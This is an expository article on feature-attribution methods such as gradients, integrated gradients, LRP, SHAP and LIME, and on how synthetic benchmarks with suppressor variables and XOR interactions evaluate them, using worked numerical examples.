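# How feature-attribution methods handle interactions and moving patterns in synthetic benchmarks

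## Attribution methods and why they are tested on synthetic data

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of numbers called input features (such as the brightness of each pixel, or a patient's age and blood pressure) and returns an output, such as a score for the class "tumour". An attribution method gives each input feature a score meant to express how much that feature contributed to the output. The full list of scores is called an attribution map. For images, researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the picture.

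For example, the model f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0·x₃ returns 4 for the input (2, 1, 5). One sensible attribution map is (6, −2, 0), because the first feature added 6, the second subtracted 2, and the third contributed nothing, although its value is the largest. A person can read this map directly from the formula. An image classifier has thousands of input features or more, and no formula that a person could read this way. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods for such models, and these often return different maps for the same prediction.

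Some methods produce one map per prediction, and others produce one map for the whole model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts the outcome of patients in critical care. A global method gives age the same score for everyone, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. A map that serves a whole dataset is a static map, and averaging the per-sample maps also produces one. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) averaged per-sample maps in the image benchmark *XAI-TRIS* where the informative pattern had a fixed position, but could not do so where it moved.

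### The standard methods

Write f(x) for the output under study, usually the score of one class. The simplest map is the gradient,

mᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in feature i. For the small linear model it is (3, −2, 0) at every input. Multiplying each entry by the feature's value gives input times gradient, xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, which here recovers (6, −2, 0). The multiplication has a side effect that Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out: a feature whose value is 0 always scores 0. If an image file encodes black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

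Gradients have a different weakness where the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input:

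IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line approximate the integral.

The reference x′ is the baseline input, which represents the absence of features. A reference is hard to avoid because crediting a feature with an effect means comparing the output with what it would have been without that feature, and a network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for each one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, such as an all-black image. Changing the baseline in the linear model from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) changes the integrated gradients from (6, −2, 0) to (3, 0, 0). The second feature's attribution becomes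 zero because the feature now equals its reference value. Both results are valid descriptions of the same output, relative to different baselines.

Both maps also add up. The first sums to 4, which is the output minus the output at the zero baseline, and the second sums to 3, which is 4 − 1. Completeness is the name for this property:

Σᵢ mᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness requires attributions to sum to the change in output from a baseline. Integrated gradients satisfy it for practically any network, but input times gradient does so only for linear models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the formulas behind these methods, uses the product f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) as a test case. Against a zero baseline, the output changes by 1, and integrated gradients assign ½ to each feature. Input times gradient assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2. Completeness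 fixes the total but not how it is divided between the features. With the baseline (1, 0), integrated gradients give (0, 1), which also satisfies completeness.

The gradients of deep networks also fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad averages them over n copies of the input, each with fresh random noise εₖ:

m̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ m(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

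Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients, whereas Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values. With enough noisy copies of the input, the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It treats the output f(x) as a stock of "relevance" and distributes it layer by layer. Each unit j passes its share Rⱼ down to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

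Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Each step preserves the total, so the scores at the input sum to f(x) itself and not to f(x) − f(x′). DeepLIFT is a close relative that propagates differences. It compares the activity of every unit with its activity under a baseline input, and its contributions Cᵢ satisfy Σᵢ Cᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of small images, called feature maps, that record where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. It weights each feature map Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

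L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The result has one value per position in that layer. This is usually far coarser than the image, so software enlarges the result to full size. Completeness does not hold for the pixels.

The remaining methods need no gradients, only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion replaces a feature or patch p by a reference value and records the drop, f(x) − f(x without p). LIME runs the model on many masked versions of the input and fits a simple linear model g to the outputs. It chooses g to minimise

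Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))²,

usually with a penalty for complexity. Here z lists which features the mask keeps, x_z is the masked input, and π(z) gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average of that change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

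φᵢ = Σ_S (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where d is the number of features, S runs over the sets of features that do not contain i, and v(S) is the output with only the features in S present. In the product example the feature that arrives second always brings the whole change, so each gets ½. Occlusion gives each feature 1, since deleting either one takes the output to 0. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations, which is out of the question for images. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, a set of approximations to Shapley values, and showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction by a sum with one term per feature.

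Input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values all return (6, −2, 0) on the linear model with a zero baseline. This does not imply that they will agree on a non-linear model.

### Why real data rarely supply the answer

When two attribution maps of the same photograph differ, there is usually no correct answer to check them against. Smilkov and colleagues therefore inspected 200 images by eye to see whether the highlights lay on the object. This measures agreement with human expectation, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, calls plausibility and distinguishes from fidelity, the match between a map and what the model does. Checking maps against a box drawn around the object has the same problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a network that may recognize a bird partly by the background where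 such birds tend to appear, in which case a map confined to the bird is wrong. Similarly, Sundararajan and colleagues' method highlighted the leaf as well as the insect in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, and it is impossible to tell from the picture alone whether the network used the leaf or the method erred.

To avoid relying on human judgement, researchers often delete the features that a map ranks highest, run the model again, and measure how far the output falls. A steeper fall is taken to mean a better map. Researchers call this a test of faithfulness. But an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. *AttributionLab* (2023) simulated this effect in a controlled setting where the correct attribution was known by design, and removal tests ranked attribution methods quite differently than a comparison with the correct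 attribution did. A test known as ROAR retrains the model on the altered data so that the inputs are no longer unfamiliar, but it then measures a new model rather than the one the map described.

Removal tests can also be circular. Deleting one feature and recording the drop is exactly what occlusion does, so a test that scores maps by single deletions will favour occlusion by construction. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the general complaint that such tests mostly compute how similar a method is to the test. For one of them, infidelity, the point follows from the algebra. Infidelity draws random perturbations I and averages the squared gap between the change that the map m predicts, mᵀI, and the change that occurs, f(x) − f(x − I). This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and Sarpong and Commey give its solution:

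m⋆ = E(I Iᵀ)⁻¹ · E(I · (f(x) − f(x − I))).

The choice of perturbations therefore determines the test's best map, m⋆, and the score of any other map depends on its distance from m⋆.

Tests of explanations can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency is the loss in output when one keeps only the chosen features (small is good), and comprehensiveness is the loss when one deletes them (large is good). Suppose the output is 0.8·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃, every feature equals 1, and deletion means setting a feature to 0. Keeping only feature 1 loses 0.2 and keeping only feature 3 loses 0.8, so feature 1 scores better on sufficiency. Deleting feature 1 loses nothing, because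 feature 2 keeps the maximum at 1, while deleting feature 3 loses 0.2, so feature 3 scores better on comprehensiveness.

Haufe and colleagues also object that removal tests, like the methods they evaluate, count a feature as important if the model does worse without it. This includes suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the target by themselves and only help the model cancel noise.

### The parts of a synthetic benchmark

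In a synthetic benchmark, the experimenter writes the generator, the program that produces the data, and so knows which features carry information about the class. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for building such benchmarks, constructs each sample by adding a class-specific pattern to a background such as random noise. The pattern is zero outside a certain window. In one example, each sample is a series of 100 time steps. Class 0 samples contain a single pulse and class 1 samples contain a burst of oscillation, each filling 30 per cent of the series at a random position. The package stores each sample's window as a ground-truth mask, with ones inside the window and zeros outside.

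The benchmark also needs a model to explain, and most experimenters train one on the generated data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label in the data, which the mask records, from the features that influence the trained model's prediction, which an attribution method has access to. Scoring the method against the mask assumes that the two sets match. The usual argument for this is that a model with high accuracy must be using the pattern if nothing else separates the classes. Baer warns that this argument fails when the generator leaves an accidental difference between the classes, such as in overall signal statistics, that the model can exploit instead. A model may also need only part of the pattern. Clark and colleagues accept this as equally correct,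 so they prefer scores that penalise false-positive attribution (credit given outside the mask) more than omissions inside it.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap by setting the weights of small networks by hand so that each computes a known function. A poor map then can't be the fault of a badly trained model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues narrow the gap by keeping the trained model and generating the same sample again without one component, such as a bird's wings. They use the resulting change in the model's output as the correct score for that component. This avoids holes in the image, but the correct score is again f(x) − f(x without the part), the formula for occlusion. Under this formula, features 1 and 2 in the max(x₁, x₂) model above would both have a correct score of 0.

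A score then compares the map with the mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. If the mask for the opening example contained only the first feature, then, using absolute values, the map (6, −2, 0) would score 6/8 = 0.75. Relevance rank accuracy measures whether the highest-ranked features lie inside the mask, and the same map would get a perfect score.

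A score like 0.75 means little without a minimum standard. Clark and colleagues set one using model-ignorant baselines, which are maps made without using the model: two edge-detection filters, random numbers, and the input image itself. These are unrelated to the baseline input. If an edge filter scores as well as an attribution method, the method's score is no evidence that its maps reveal anything about the model. Even if the method clearly outscores these baselines, the result may not generalize, because no generator covers every realistic setting. Haufe and colleagues consider such benchmarks mainly useful for finding failures and supplying counterexamples.

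Benchmarks differ mainly in how the generator links the pattern to the class. In a linear problem, each informative feature shifts up or down with the class, so it is informative by itself, although noise shared between features can complicate this. In an interaction problem, the class depends on a combination of features. In the XOR problem, for instance, it depends on whether two signals agree or differ, so neither signal alone predicts the class. In a problem with random position, the pattern appears in a different place in each sample, so no static map can be correct for all samples.

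## Linear problems and noise variables that a model uses

A linear model is the easiest kind to explain, because anyone can read its weights. Its attribution maps can still give large scores to features that have nothing to do with the target. The smallest example has two features,

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d,

where s is the signal that the model should recover and d is noise that is independent of s. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used it to describe brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain response mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves x₁ − x₂ = s, so the exact solution has the weights (1, −1).

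Suppose s = 1 and d = 3. The input is (4, 3) and the output is 4 − 3 = 1, which is correct. Input times gradient gives the map (4, −3). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same map, as they do for any linear model. The scores add up to the output, as completeness requires, but x₂, which carries no information about s, gets a score three times as large as the output in magnitude. If d were 30 instead of 3, the map for the same prediction would be (31, −30).

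The input is the sum of a signal part (1, 0) and a noise part (3, 3). Multiplying each by the weights gives (1, 0) and (3, −3). The two noise terms cancel in the model's sum but remain visible in a map, which lists them separately. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) trace the noisy look of LRP heatmaps to this effect in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. The noise also raises the score of x₁ to 4, although the signal contributed only 1.

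A feature like x₂, which is informative only once x₁ is known, is called a suppressor variable. For example, if x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, then s must be 1. If s is +1 or −1 with equal probability and d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the best classifier that uses only x₁ is right 63 per cent of the time. One that uses only x₂ is right half the time, and one that uses both is always right. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues' 2024 paper, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will still correct for age.

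### How much weight an optimal model gives to a suppressor

In the example above, the same noise reaches both features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied the more general case where the noise in the two features is only correlated. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = y + η₁, x₂ = η₂.

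The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only x₁ depends on the class.

When two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier is linear, and its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Here the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), and only the first column of Σ⁻¹ matters. That column is proportional to (s₂², −c·s₁·s₂). Dividing its second entry by its first gives

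w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂.

The quantity c·s₁/s₂ is the slope of the best linear prediction of η₁ from η₂, so the classifier uses x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁ and subtracts the estimate. The weight on x₂ is zero only if c = 0, and it grows without limit as s₂ shrinks, because the model has to scale up the smaller noise in x₂ before subtracting it.

When c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the ratio is 0.8/0.387 ≈ 2.07 and the unit-length weights are (0.44, 0.90), so the suppressor x₂ has about twice the weight of x₁, the only informative feature. Using the suppressor raises the share of cases classified correctly from 84 per cent with x₁ alone to 95 per cent. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor may rank first.

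Wilming and colleagues then derived what each of about a dozen methods assigns to x₂ when the model is this optimal classifier. The table lists the main results, where w₂ is the suppressor's weight.

| Method | Score for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | w₂ |
| LIME | proportional to w₂ |
| Integrated gradients | w₂(x₂ − x₂′), with x₂′ the baseline value |
| SHAP, missing features drawn independently of the known ones | w₂x₂ |
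| SHAP, missing features drawn conditionally on the known ones | ½·w₂(x₂ − E[x₂ given x₁]) |
| Setting the feature's weight to zero (a removal test) | w₂²s₂² |
| Permutation importance (shuffling the feature's values) | 2w₂²s₂² |
| Activation pattern | 0 |
| FIRM (spread of the average output given the feature) | 0 |

Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision, also change x₂ whenever c is not 0. The importance given to x₂ varies widely between methods. With the numbers above, permutation importance ranks the informative feature first, with 1.11 for x₁ and 0.24 for x₂, while the gradient ranks the suppressor first. The removal test also gives x₂ a positive score, so it can't be used to detect other methods that do the same.

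The methods that return zero all use the distribution of the data. FIRM, for example, measures how much the average output changes with x₂ when x₁ varies with it as in the data. The optimal classifier subtracts just enough noise to keep that average constant, so FIRM returns zero.

Methods that use the data distribution can still give credit to a noise variable. Conditional Shapley values define v(S) as the average output over data points that share the known values of the features in S. In the two-variable example with s = ±1, a noise standard deviation of 3 and the input (4, 3), the average output is 0 with nothing known, 0 with only x₂ known, 0.42 with only x₁ known and 1 with both known. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of 0.71 and x₂ a score of 0.29. These scores are much less extreme than (4, −3), but x₂ still gets credit because one of the two orders adds it after x₁,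 when it is informative.

### Activation patterns and their extension to networks

The 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues distinguishes backward models from forward models. A backward model extracts the signal from the data, as a classifier does with the weighted sum wᵀx. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the data, x = a·s + noise, where the vector a, called the activation pattern, shows where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues stress the difference because a surgeon who treats classifier weights as a map of some brain function might cut in the wrong place.

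For a linear model, the conversion from weights to pattern is a single multiplication by the covariance matrix of the data:

a = Cov(x) · w.

In the two-variable example, let s have variance 1 and d have variance 9. Then x₁ has variance 10, x₂ has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives

(10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0).

The suppressor, x₂, scores exactly zero. Cov(x)·w gives the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which here is s, and x₂ does not vary with s.

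The result also holds when the model can't remove the noise completely. In another example from the same paper, the class means are ±1.5 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and the noise has variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2). They raise the correlation with the class label from 0.83, for x₁ alone, to 0.92. The difference between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, for a total of 3.27, and the pattern is

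(3.27 − 2·0.30, −0.30 + 2·0.15) = (2.67, 0).

This depends on the model being good. If the first model subtracted only half of the noise, with weights (1, −½), the pattern would be (5.5, 4.5). The large second entry is a fair description because the model's output still contains much of the noise and varies with x₂. A pattern is also a static map.

Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by treating each neuron as a small linear model. A neuron with weights w computes y = wᵀx from its inputs. Their method estimates the signal part of those inputs as a·y and chooses a so that what remains, x − a·y, has no covariance with y. This leads to

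a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y),

which is the activation pattern up to a constant. Many networks apply a ReLU after the weighted sum, so a neuron only needs to filter out the noise that occurs when y is positive. The authors therefore estimate one pattern for positive y and another for negative y.

PatternNet then runs the usual backward pass for a gradient, but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern to estimate the signal in the input. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the products wᵢaᵢ and returns contributions to the output. On the two-variable example, PatternNet gives the direction (1, 0), and PatternAttribution gives the same result, (1·1, −1·0) = (1, 0). Integrated gradients would also return (1, 0) if the baseline input were (3, 3), the noise part of this particular sample. PatternAttribution in effect learns such a baseline from the data.

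Two experiments tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The first removed the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well a linear formula could still predict the neuron's output from the rest. A good estimate should leave little that predicts the output. Beyond the first layers, using the weights as the signal direction did hardly better than using random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This suggests that neurons in real networks also use much of their weight to cancel noise. The second experiment replaced 9×9-pixel patches with their mean colour, in the order given by each heatmap. The classifier's confidence fell fastest for PatternAttribution with separate patterns for positive and negative y. With a single pattern per neuron, the heatmaps did worse than those from LRP, and only random order did worse still.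 Given the problems with removal tests, the first experiment is the better evidence. Neither experiment shows that the heatmap of a whole network leaves out suppressors, because it isn't known which features of the photographs are suppressors.

### A linear benchmark with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built a dataset where such a list exists. Each sample is an image of 8×8 pixels,

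x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η,

where y is the class (+1 or −1), ρ is a random number unrelated to the class, and η is noise with random correlations between all pixels. The signal pattern a consists of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. The noise pattern d, which the authors call the distractor, has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The two overlap in the upper left, and a model can clean up that corner by subtracting what it reads in the upper right. The ground-truth mask contains the pixels where a is not zero, so any score in the right half of the image is a false positive.

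The weight λ₁ took five values from 0 to 0.08, and the remaining weight was split evenly between distractor and noise. Each value had 100 datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. The models were linear classifiers, fitted as an ordinary logistic regression and as a one-layer neural network. Both were almost perfectly accurate at λ₁ = 0.08 and at chance on the validation images at λ₁ = 0.

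Two scores compare the absolute values of a map with the mask. AUROC is the probability that a random informative pixel outranks a random uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance. The other score is the share of informative pixels among those above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90 per cent of the uninformative pixels fall below it. This second score hardly penalises a map for missing part of the signal.

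With a strong signal, the activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, a generalisation of LRP, scored in the middle, even though SHAP ran with the option that accounts for correlated features. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. Permutation importance and LRP assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which holds only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which holds only signal. A harder version had no lower left blob, so the noise pattern covered the whole signal. The precision of the methods sensitive to suppressors then dropped sharply.

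The ranking agrees with the algebra, but two features of the design favour the top-ranked methods. First, the mask marks the pixels that covary with the class. The activation pattern estimates that same covariance, with the model's output in place of the class, so it is almost guaranteed a near-perfect score once the model is accurate. Second, the signal is in the same position in every image. PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced maps for single images that closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image in question. Such maps score well here but would fail if the pattern changed position.

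It is less clear how often suppressors matter in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argued that the brain-imaging examples relied on unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting patient, split them into two invented conditions, and added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 of the electrodes in one condition. When the signal was weak, two kinds of linear classifier gave weight to the wrong electrodes, though these rarely ranked among the ten most heavily weighted. The errors disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

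This does not contradict the formula for w₂/w₁, which has no term for signal strength, because the formula describes the best possible classifier. A classifier trained on about a hundred trials gains little from cancelling noise once the signal alone separates the conditions, and it may never learn to do so. The authors concede that it is hard to tell which situation a real dataset is in.

### What a correct map should report

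The arithmetic behind the map (4, −3) is correct. Whether the map is wrong depends on its purpose, and researchers disagree about what that purpose is.

Haufe and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that a method should have the statistical association property, meaning that it gives non-zero scores only to features that are individually associated with the target. They argue for this because people use maps to check models against expert knowledge, discover relationships, and decide what to change. In hiring, for instance, a high score for sex could mean that the model favours one sex, or that it removes a sex-related distortion from another feature so that its output no longer depends on sex. The same score could therefore require opposite responses. Similarly, a person who changes a suppressor to get a better prediction may change the prediction without changing the real outcome.

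*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the properties of an object in the world from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of the causal relations in the world. An input's importance is therefore the change in output when that input is set and the others are drawn from their usual joint distribution, ignoring their correlation with it. For a linear model this gives wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), which is again (4, −3) if both features have mean zero.

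Linear problems also show how a method that follows the data too closely can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the model is f = x₁, where x₁ is 0 or 1 equally often and x₂ always equals x₁. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values split the credit evenly, giving each feature ¼, even though f doesn't depend on x₂. This is a good argument against conditional Shapley values. It doesn't apply to the association property, which rules out some scores but never requires a feature to have one.

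The strongest argument for reporting x₂ is that a fault in it changes the output. Suppose s = 1 and d = 3. If the second sensor breaks and returns 0, the output rises from 1 to 4. If it returns 6, the output falls to −2 and the predicted class flips. An engineer who had seen only the map (1, 0) would have no reason to check that sensor.

Haufe and colleagues answer the claim that the model simply uses x₂ with an example in which X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂ is independent of the target Y. The optimal weights are (1, 1), and the output is exactly Y. If X₂ rises by 5 for the same Y, X₁ falls by 5 and the output stays the same. The model is sensitive to X₂ only at combinations of inputs that never occur. The same weights would be right for two independent measurements that each contain information about the target, but in that case a high x₂ would be real evidence. A method that uses only the model and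 the input must return the same map in both situations. No refinement of such a method can change this, because the situations differ only in their data. A defender of model-based maps can accept the point and answer that questions about the data need a separate analysis, such as checking whether x₂ correlates with the target.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between conditional Shapley values and ones that ignore correlations depends on the application. They trained a model on loan data and reset hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the values that ignore correlations. This is close to true by definition, because in a linear model those values measure the effect of exactly such a reset, so their other experiment is more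 informative. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, the conditional values recovered more of the 40. Switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes worked about as well, and took seconds instead of six hours.

Chen and colleagues' "true to the data" is a different standard from the association property, because conditional Shapley values still give the suppressor 0.29 in the two-variable example. These values can also credit a feature that the model never received. In a model of five-year mortality trained without body mass index, body mass index still got a sizeable score because it correlated with other features. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive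 feature that someone deliberately left out.

The two sides differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs a list of every input the model uses, including suppressors. In the 2021 benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the target. That leaves only x₁ in the two-variable example and in Janzing and colleagues' example, but it would not help the engineer with the broken sensor.

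The choice of mask determines whether a benchmark treats attribution to a noise variable that the model uses as correct. The map (4, −3) has a relevance mass accuracy of 4/7, or 0.57, if the mask contains only x₁, and 1 if it contains every feature in the formula x₁ − x₂. A low score on data with correlated noise, including images with smoothed backgrounds, is therefore evidence that a method is poor at locating the signal, but it does not show that the method misdescribes the model.

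Under the association property, both signals in the XOR problem must score zero, even though together they completely determine the class. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that class information can lie entirely in the dependencies between features, and left a definition for such cases to later work.

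## XOR and multiplied patterns worked by hand

Most attribution methods lack the statistical association property, but many of them still find both signals in the XOR problem. Their success depends on the baseline input, how the researcher averages scores over samples, and how the trained model behaves between the data points.

The simplest version has two features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the true function

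f(x) = x₁x₂.

The output, which is also the class, is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ.

### Finding the features without showing the interaction

As in the earlier product example, integrated gradients and Shapley values at (1, 1) with a zero baseline give each feature ½, and occlusion gives each 1. The gradient is (x₂, x₁) = (1, 1).

LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs of the four masked versions, which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four have equal weight, each feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature minus the average without it, or ½ − 0 = ½.

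The additive function (x₁ + x₂)/2 also outputs 1 at (1, 1), and three of the five methods give it the same map as the product:

| Method, with a zero baseline where needed | x₁x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| LIME with equal weights | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The map (½, ½) correctly identifies both features, but it is the same for the additive function, where each feature has an effect by itself, and the product, where neither does. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes the general point that surrogate and Shapley methods, gradient and path methods, and perturbation methods can all mask interactions. Here, the gradient and occlusion give different maps for the two functions, but they give (1, 1) for both the product and x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction.

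Some evidence of the interaction lies outside the map. The occlusion scores sum to 2, although the output changed by only 1. LIME's formula misses each of the four outputs by ¼, whereas it fits the additive function exactly. Comparing maps for several inputs also helps reveal the interaction. At (1, −1), integrated gradients are (−½, −½) for the product and (½, −½) for the additive function. x₁ has the same value as before, but its score in the product has changed sign because x₂ changed. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes an earlier method for genetic sequences that measures this kind of change directly. It also introduces a pair score that applies integrated gradients to integrated gradients.

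Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain why methods divide the same output differently. They expand the model around the baseline into independent effects, which involve one feature, and interaction effects, which involve several. All fourteen methods turn out to be weighted sums of these effects. As an example, they take a classifier that scores a scene as a study room by

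3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the output is 5. Shapley values give the book its own 3 plus a third of the joint 2, for a total of 3⅔, and give the desk and the lamp ⅔ each. Occlusion gives every object the whole joint effect, so the scores are 5, 2 and 2, which sum to 9.

Deng and colleagues call an allocation faithful if each independent effect goes to its own feature and each interaction effect goes to the features involved, in full and only once. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet these conditions, but occlusion does not because it counts the joint effect three times. The conditions don't require a map to show that an interaction exists, and the allocation (½, ½) satisfies all of them.

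They also class input times gradient as a method that uses only an independent effect, yet it returns (1, 1) for the product x₁x₂. It takes the derivative at the input, where the slope in x₁ is x₂. Derivatives taken at the zero baseline would both be 0 and miss the product.

When only the full group of features has any effect, Shapley values split it evenly because symmetry and completeness require equal shares. Sarpong and Commey use this step in outlining why the Shapley formula is unique. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that integrated gradients instead divide each polynomial term in proportion to the features' exponents, so x₁²x₂ gives ⅔ of its value to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that under a continuity condition, how a gradient-based method divides such terms determines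 the method completely, at least for functions that have a power series.

The exponent rule matters for trained models because the data may not determine the exponents. If the inputs are always ±1, then x₂³ = x₂, and a fitted model that computes x₁x₂³ makes the same predictions as one that computes x₁x₂. At (1, 1), the integrated gradients of x₁x₂³ are (¼, ¾), while its Shapley values are still (½, ½).

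### The same problem with inputs of 0 and 1

Suppose that the data file codes the features as 0 and 1, and the class as 1 when they differ. The function is now

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

At (1, 1) the output is 0 and the gradient is (1 − 2x₂, 1 − 2x₁) = (−1, −1). Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, usually (0, 0), to the input. At each point (α, α) on this line, the slope in each feature is 1 − 2α, which is positive on the first half, negative on the second, and averages to 0. The integrated gradients are therefore (0, 0).

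Shapley values are also (0, 0), because the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, the second brings it back to 0, and each feature comes first in half the orderings. The equal-weight LIME fit gives (0, 0) as well. All three methods identified both features under the old coding. Occlusion still gives (−1, −1).

In Deng and colleagues' terms, each feature at (1, 1) has an independent effect of 1, and the pair has an interaction effect of −2. Shapley values and integrated gradients add half of the −2 to each feature's 1, so the effects cancel to 0. Occlusion adds all of it, which gives −1. The ±1 version of XOR with a zero baseline has no independent effects, so whether XOR is a pure interaction depends on the baseline.

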